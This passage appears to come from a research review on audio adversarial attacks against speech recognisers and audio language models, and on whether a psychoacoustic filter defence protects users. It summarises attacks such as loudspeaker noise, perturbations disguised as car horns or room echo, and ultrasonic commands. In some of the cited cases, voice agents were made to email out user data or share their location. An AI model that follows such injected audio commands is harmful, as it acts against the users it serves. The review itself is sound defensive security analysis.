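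Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions*, simulated 113 car microphones with upper frequency limits between 4,000 and 20,000 Hz. The limit had no measurable effect on the accuracy of the smallest version of Whisper, but road noise did. This was a mild test of filtering, because the simulated microphones weaken high frequencies gradually rather than removing them. It also used only 20 sentences, which Buccoli and colleagues suspect may have been in Whisper's training data.

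Recognisers fail when the frequency band gets narrow enough. In *CIS-BWE* (2025), which describes software that restores missing high frequencies, DeepSpeech had a word error rate of 2.1% on audio sampled at 16,000 Hz, 6.14% at 8,000 Hz and 90.01% at 4,000 Hz. These sampling rates preserve frequencies up to 8,000, 4,000 and 2,000 Hz respectively. The 2.1% is hard to reconcile with the 49% that Wang and colleagues found for DeepSpeech and Sphinx on recordings partly from the same collection, so the rise in errors as the band narrows is more informative than the individual error rates.

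Lost bandwidth also leaves some of a modern recogniser's input nearly empty. The largest versions of Whisper divide the spectrum into 128 bands. According to *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task* (2026), which covers Arabic speech from eight countries, 43% of those bands received practically nothing because the recordings had almost no energy above 4,000 Hz. The noisier half of each country's recordings had a WER 8.6 points higher than the quieter half. The recordings were too similar, and eight countries too few, to tell whether bandwidth also affected WER.

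Retraining helps here, as it did for Kaldi. *Responsible ASR* (2026) reports that Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 28.7% on English customer-service calls, while a model with about a sixteenth as many parameters had 12.3% after training on such calls. That training also exposed the smaller model to the way agents and customers talk. This may have helped more than exposure to narrowband audio, since Google's recogniser for telephone speech still had a WER of 27.2%.

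A fixed filter can even improve recognition when the frequencies it removes contain no speech. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes a telephone agent that isolates the caller's voice before transcribing it. The calls contained a faint, even noise above the telephone band, which was absent from the isolation software's training data. Removing everything above 3,800 Hz beforehand raised the number of correctly recognised words from 120 to 170 with one version of the software and from 165 to 180 with another. The test covered only six noisy calls, but it suggests that DOMPTEUR's band-pass filter might have helped Kaldi because the network no longer had to learn to ignore certain uninformative cells.

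### Which speakers lose most

An upper cut-off affects some voices more than others. In the study of 20 speakers that Monson and colleagues cite, the hiss of "s" and "z" peaked at 7,500 Hz on average for women and 6,200 Hz for men, so a cut-off at 7,000 Hz keeps the average man's peak and removes the average woman's. For "sh", the averages were 4,300 Hz for women and 3,300 Hz for men, so a cut-off at 4,000 Hz would have the same effect.

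Current recognisers use high frequencies. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) found that the frequencies that most influenced a modern recogniser's output for "s" and "z" were often above 4,000 Hz. People can use them too. In *Gender and vocal production mode discrimination using the high frequencies*, Monson, Lotto and Story (2014) found that listeners who heard only the high frequencies of a voice could tell men from women and make out the words of "The Star-Spangled Banner".

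Telephone codecs can degrade women's speech more than men's. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*, ran recordings of 630 American speakers through common codecs and used software to estimate the loss in quality. With G.711, the standard codec of telephone networks, women's recordings scored more than a standard deviation below men's. With Opus, an internet codec, the gap shrank to about a quarter of a standard deviation at the highest setting, which preserves more of the sound. Age, dialect and race made little or no difference. They suspect that telephone codecs suit the spectrum of men's voices better, but they did not measure recognition errors.

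Studies of recognition errors on unfiltered speech differ on which speakers have higher error rates. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025), a small version of Whisper had a WER of 11.69% for women and 9.07% for men. In *Voice of India* (2026), a comparison of current recognisers on Indian languages, the systems did slightly better on women's speech, and speakers aged 18 to 22 had higher error rates than those over 45. The training data and the language seem to matter at least as much as the pitch of the voice, so nobody can predict from the acoustics alone how large a gap a filter would create between groups of speakers.

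Eisenhofer and colleagues give one error rate for all eight speakers, and their test set contains no children. Their results could be split by speaker using the transcripts at each margin, without new recordings. Measuring the error rate for children would require a new test set, and the evidence on high frequencies is strongest for them.

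## Attacks that are audible but not suspicious

Eisenhofer and colleagues write that an attack people can hear "significantly loses its malicious impact in practice". Their attack experiments and listening test don't show what a person does after hearing the noise. The filter protects people only if somebody hears the noise and finds it suspicious.

Most of the recent evidence comes from attacks on audio language models, which take in sound and text and produce a reply. Some of these models can also use tools, such as web search or email, so a command can lead to an action without anyone reading a transcript. No published attack of this kind seems to have targeted a system with a psychoacoustic filter.

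### Noise from a loudspeaker

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed four seconds of noise meant to make Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model, output a phrase the attacker had chosen. They played the noise on an HP Chromebook, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Three versions of the noise never worked. Two others, designed to better withstand the distortions of loudspeakers and microphones, worked in 70% and 100% of attempts.

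Each of those percentages is based on ten outputs, apparently sampled from a single recording. The only phrase the researchers name in their tests with recorded noise is "Hey Qwen", which would only wake an assistant. Longer phrases, such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events", worked every time when the researchers fed the noise to the model as a file. The model produced the words but had no calendar, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant would have carried out the command.

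Sadasivan and colleagues describe the noise as stealthy but report no listening test. They capped its peak at a tenth of the largest value an audio file can hold, a limit that doesn't account for human hearing, and played it without a carrier to mask it. People in a quiet room would almost certainly hear it. A psychoacoustic filter would also let much of it through, because the noise is loud enough to be audible. The attack still worked every time when the model was instructed to ignore background noise.

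Raising or lowering the sampling rate by a fifth stopped the recorded noise completely, although the original file still worked as an attack. Noise-reduction software stopped the recorded noise only when set to full strength. EnCodec, a neural codec, stopped it at all five compression levels.

Sadasivan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about these changes, but they expect one to succeed, because their noise survived shifts in time only when they accounted for shifts while computing it. In Prescott and colleagues' experiments with neural codecs, much of the codecs' apparent protection disappeared under a better-designed attack, which supports this expectation.

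Keeping the noise quiet makes the attacker's job much harder. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* reports that the best version, which mildly penalized sound above the masking threshold, produced the exact target sentence in 4 of 10 playbacks and took 11.5 hours to compute. Without the penalty, the computation took an hour and the attack failed all ten times, perhaps because the search stopped so much earlier. The attempt to make the sound imperceptible was abandoned because computing time rose steeply with the penalty. The best version still sounded like noise, though the paper includes no listening test.

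### Sounds that people expect

An attacker who cannot make a sound inaudible can make it resemble an everyday noise. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) attacked 13 open-source recognisers with sounds about one second long that resemble notification tones, car horns or the hum of ventilation. The sound plays just before somebody speaks, and the same sound works for any speaker and any words. Played through the air, it made the recogniser add a phrase chosen by the attacker before the speaker's words 91.5% of the time. Another version replaced the transcript with the attacker's sentence 89.5% of the time. The false text then carried over into voice assistants and note-taking software.

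An attack that sounds like a car horn fully meets DOMPTEUR's goal, since everyone in the room hears it. A signal-to-noise ratio would not expose it, because the sound comes before the speech and can be as loud as a normal car horn. A filter might still make such sounds harder for an attacker to find, but an experiment would be needed to confirm this.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their perturbations resemble the echo of a room. They altered audio files that a user might give to an assistant, without knowing what the user would ask. Across 13 audio language models, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%. The attack made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run web searches, download files from a source the attacker controlled and email out the user's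 information.

A listener who has the original might notice the extra echo. To anyone else, the recording sounds as if it was made in a bare room, which is not suspicious. But hiding an attack in echo may work less well against DOMPTEUR than hiding it in a car horn. An echo is weaker than the sound it follows, so part of it probably lies below the masking threshold, where the filter would delete it.

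### What people noticed

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring bystanders' reactions. Twenty volunteers asked the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in AI assistant, to check the weather and plan a route. While they spoke, the researchers played a second command to the phone. The volunteers did not know when this would happen or what it would sound like. Each completed 30 trials, and the researchers recorded whether the volunteers noticed anything odd and whether they understood the command.

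Volunteers often noticed something when commands were distorted into short pulses, but the phone still followed many of them. When the commands were in a dialect, volunteers might notice a voice without understanding what it said. The volunteers came from the researchers' laboratory and knew they were in a study, so they were probably more alert than ordinary users. The study measured whether they noticed and understood the commands, but not whether they would have stopped the phone.

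Eisenhofer and colleagues set a stricter goal for future work, in which people would hear the attacker's words in the recording. Commands in another dialect or language also show a limit of this goal, because users can hear the words without understanding them. In tests on 11 models, foreign-language commands succeeded 72% of the time on average. In those cases, the model recognized the speech correctly, but the user didn't speak the language.

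*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) measures the gap between hearing and understanding. Sixteen people rated videos with speech added at different volumes. The speech was meant to mislead Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answered questions about such videos.

| Relative volume of the added speech | Noticed a voice (% of ratings) | Understood every word (% of ratings) | Attack success on the model (%) |
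|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | n/a | n/a | 18.3 |
| 0.05 | 22.7 | 0 | 21.9 |
| 0.25 | 69.6 | 4.3 | 32.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 82.6 | 54.7 |

At a volume of 0.25, most raters noticed a voice but hardly any understood all of it, and the attack succeeded 14 percentage points more often than with the speech muted. At the highest volume, the success rate rose much more, but most raters understood every word. Forcing an attacker to be loud reduces secrecy, but there is a wide middle range of volumes at which people hear something and can't say what it is. The raters were also judging whether they had heard a voice, which a viewer at home would not do.

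The microphone turns ultrasonic commands into ordinary speech frequencies, so a filter that works on the recording detects a loud voice and keeps it, although nobody in the room heard one. In Liu, Li and colleagues' study, the phone carried out roughly 60% of such commands, and few volunteers noticed them. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) used an ABX test with five kinds of background sound, from a quiet room to a street, and found no evidence that listeners could tell the background with a near-ultrasonic attack from the background alone.

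### When nobody is listening

People often give recordings to software to avoid listening to them. Someone who wants a summary of a two-hour meeting may upload the file without playing it, so a perturbation in the second hour could be as loud as the speakers without anyone hearing it. Chen and colleagues also describe assistants that fetch audio from web pages and chat messages on their own, so the user may not know the recording exists.

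Listeners in live meetings and phone calls have little reason to object to noise. If one participant's microphone crackles, the others put up with it, and the meeting software transcribes the crackle along with everything else. In a recorded customer-service call, the caller controls half the sound. The employee who hears static is usually not the person who later reads the automatic summary, and when a voice bot takes the call, no employee hears it.

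If a microphone is always on, an attacker can play commands to it in a normal voice while its owner is out.

Even an alert listener may be too late to stop an attack. Liu, Li and colleagues describe a case in which the Doubao phone, during an ordinary conversation with its user in an office, switched on live location sharing and texted the link to the attacker. The user can switch sharing off afterwards, but by then the attacker knows where the phone was. To prevent this, a listener would have to recognise the sound as an attack and reach the phone within seconds.

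### What an audible attack costs the attacker

Audible attacks are harder to repeat. Suppose one listener in fifty would report a strange noise. An attack played to one person then has a 2% chance of drawing a report, and one played to a hundred people, if they react independently, has a chance of

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

An attacker who hides an audible command in a popular video or plays it in a station risks exposure in a way that an inaudible attacker does not. That risk shrinks if the sound is ordinary. If only one listener in 5,000 would report it, the chance that any of a hundred listeners reports it is about 2%.

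Audible attacks also leave better evidence. Any perturbation that reaches the recogniser is in the recording, but an investigator who plays it back will hear an audible one and when it occurred. This could link an unexplained payment to a burst of noise two seconds earlier. The evidence helps only if the device keeps its recordings and somebody has a reason to check them.

Playing a sound through the air limits the attacker further. In Liu, Li and colleagues' tests at half a metre, average success fell from 69% with the source directly in front of the phone to 28% with the source at a right angle to it. The attacks also reduced how often the 11 models completed the user's own request, from 76% to 25%. A user whose request fails may look at the screen, even if the attack was quiet.

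Perturbations may also fail when the attacker has no inside knowledge of the target recogniser. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes perturbations, tested only as audio files, that disrupted the recogniser they were computed for and a related one. They had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, which has a different design. But some companies publish the models behind their products, or closely related ones, which let Chen and colleagues prepare attacks on commercial agents on their own computers.

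These obstacles make it plausible that black-box attacks and attacks through the air would be noisier than those of Eisenhofer and colleagues, who expected this but did not test it. The extra noise would expose an attack that sounds like static far more readily than one that sounds like a car horn.

### When audibility protects

A listener stops an attack only by hearing it, finding it suspicious and acting in time. The chance of all three is a product:

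$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{heard}) \cdot P(\text{suspicious} \mid \text{heard}) \cdot P(\text{in time} \mid \text{suspicious})$$

A psychoacoustic filter mainly raises the chance that a listener hears an attack. In an invented example, the filter raises that chance from 20% to 100%, one in ten listeners who hear the attack becomes suspicious, and half of those react in time. The share of attacks that listeners stop then rises from 1% to 5%. Louder static may also make listeners more likely to become suspicious, but nobody has measured by how much.

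The other two factors depend on the deployment. Somebody has to be near the device whenever it accepts commands, in a place quiet enough for an odd sound to stand out. The microphone must not pick up commands from frequencies that people can't hear. The device also has to show what it is doing, for instance by announcing each action aloud, so the listener can connect the sound with its effect. The action has to be slow or reversible. A voice-controlled lamp in an occupied bedroom meets these conditions fairly well. A phone on a busy street that can send messages does not, and neither does a server that transcribes uploaded files.

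For dangerous actions, the device can ask for confirmation, which also stops inaudible attacks unless the attacker can supply the answer. Deciding when to ask is difficult. Liu, Li and colleagues built a detector that separates overlapping voices and flags a second speaker who seems to be giving a command. It raised false alarms on at most 1.5% of ordinary requests in traffic or a park, but on 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room. Users who must confirm a third of their requests may soon say yes without thinking.
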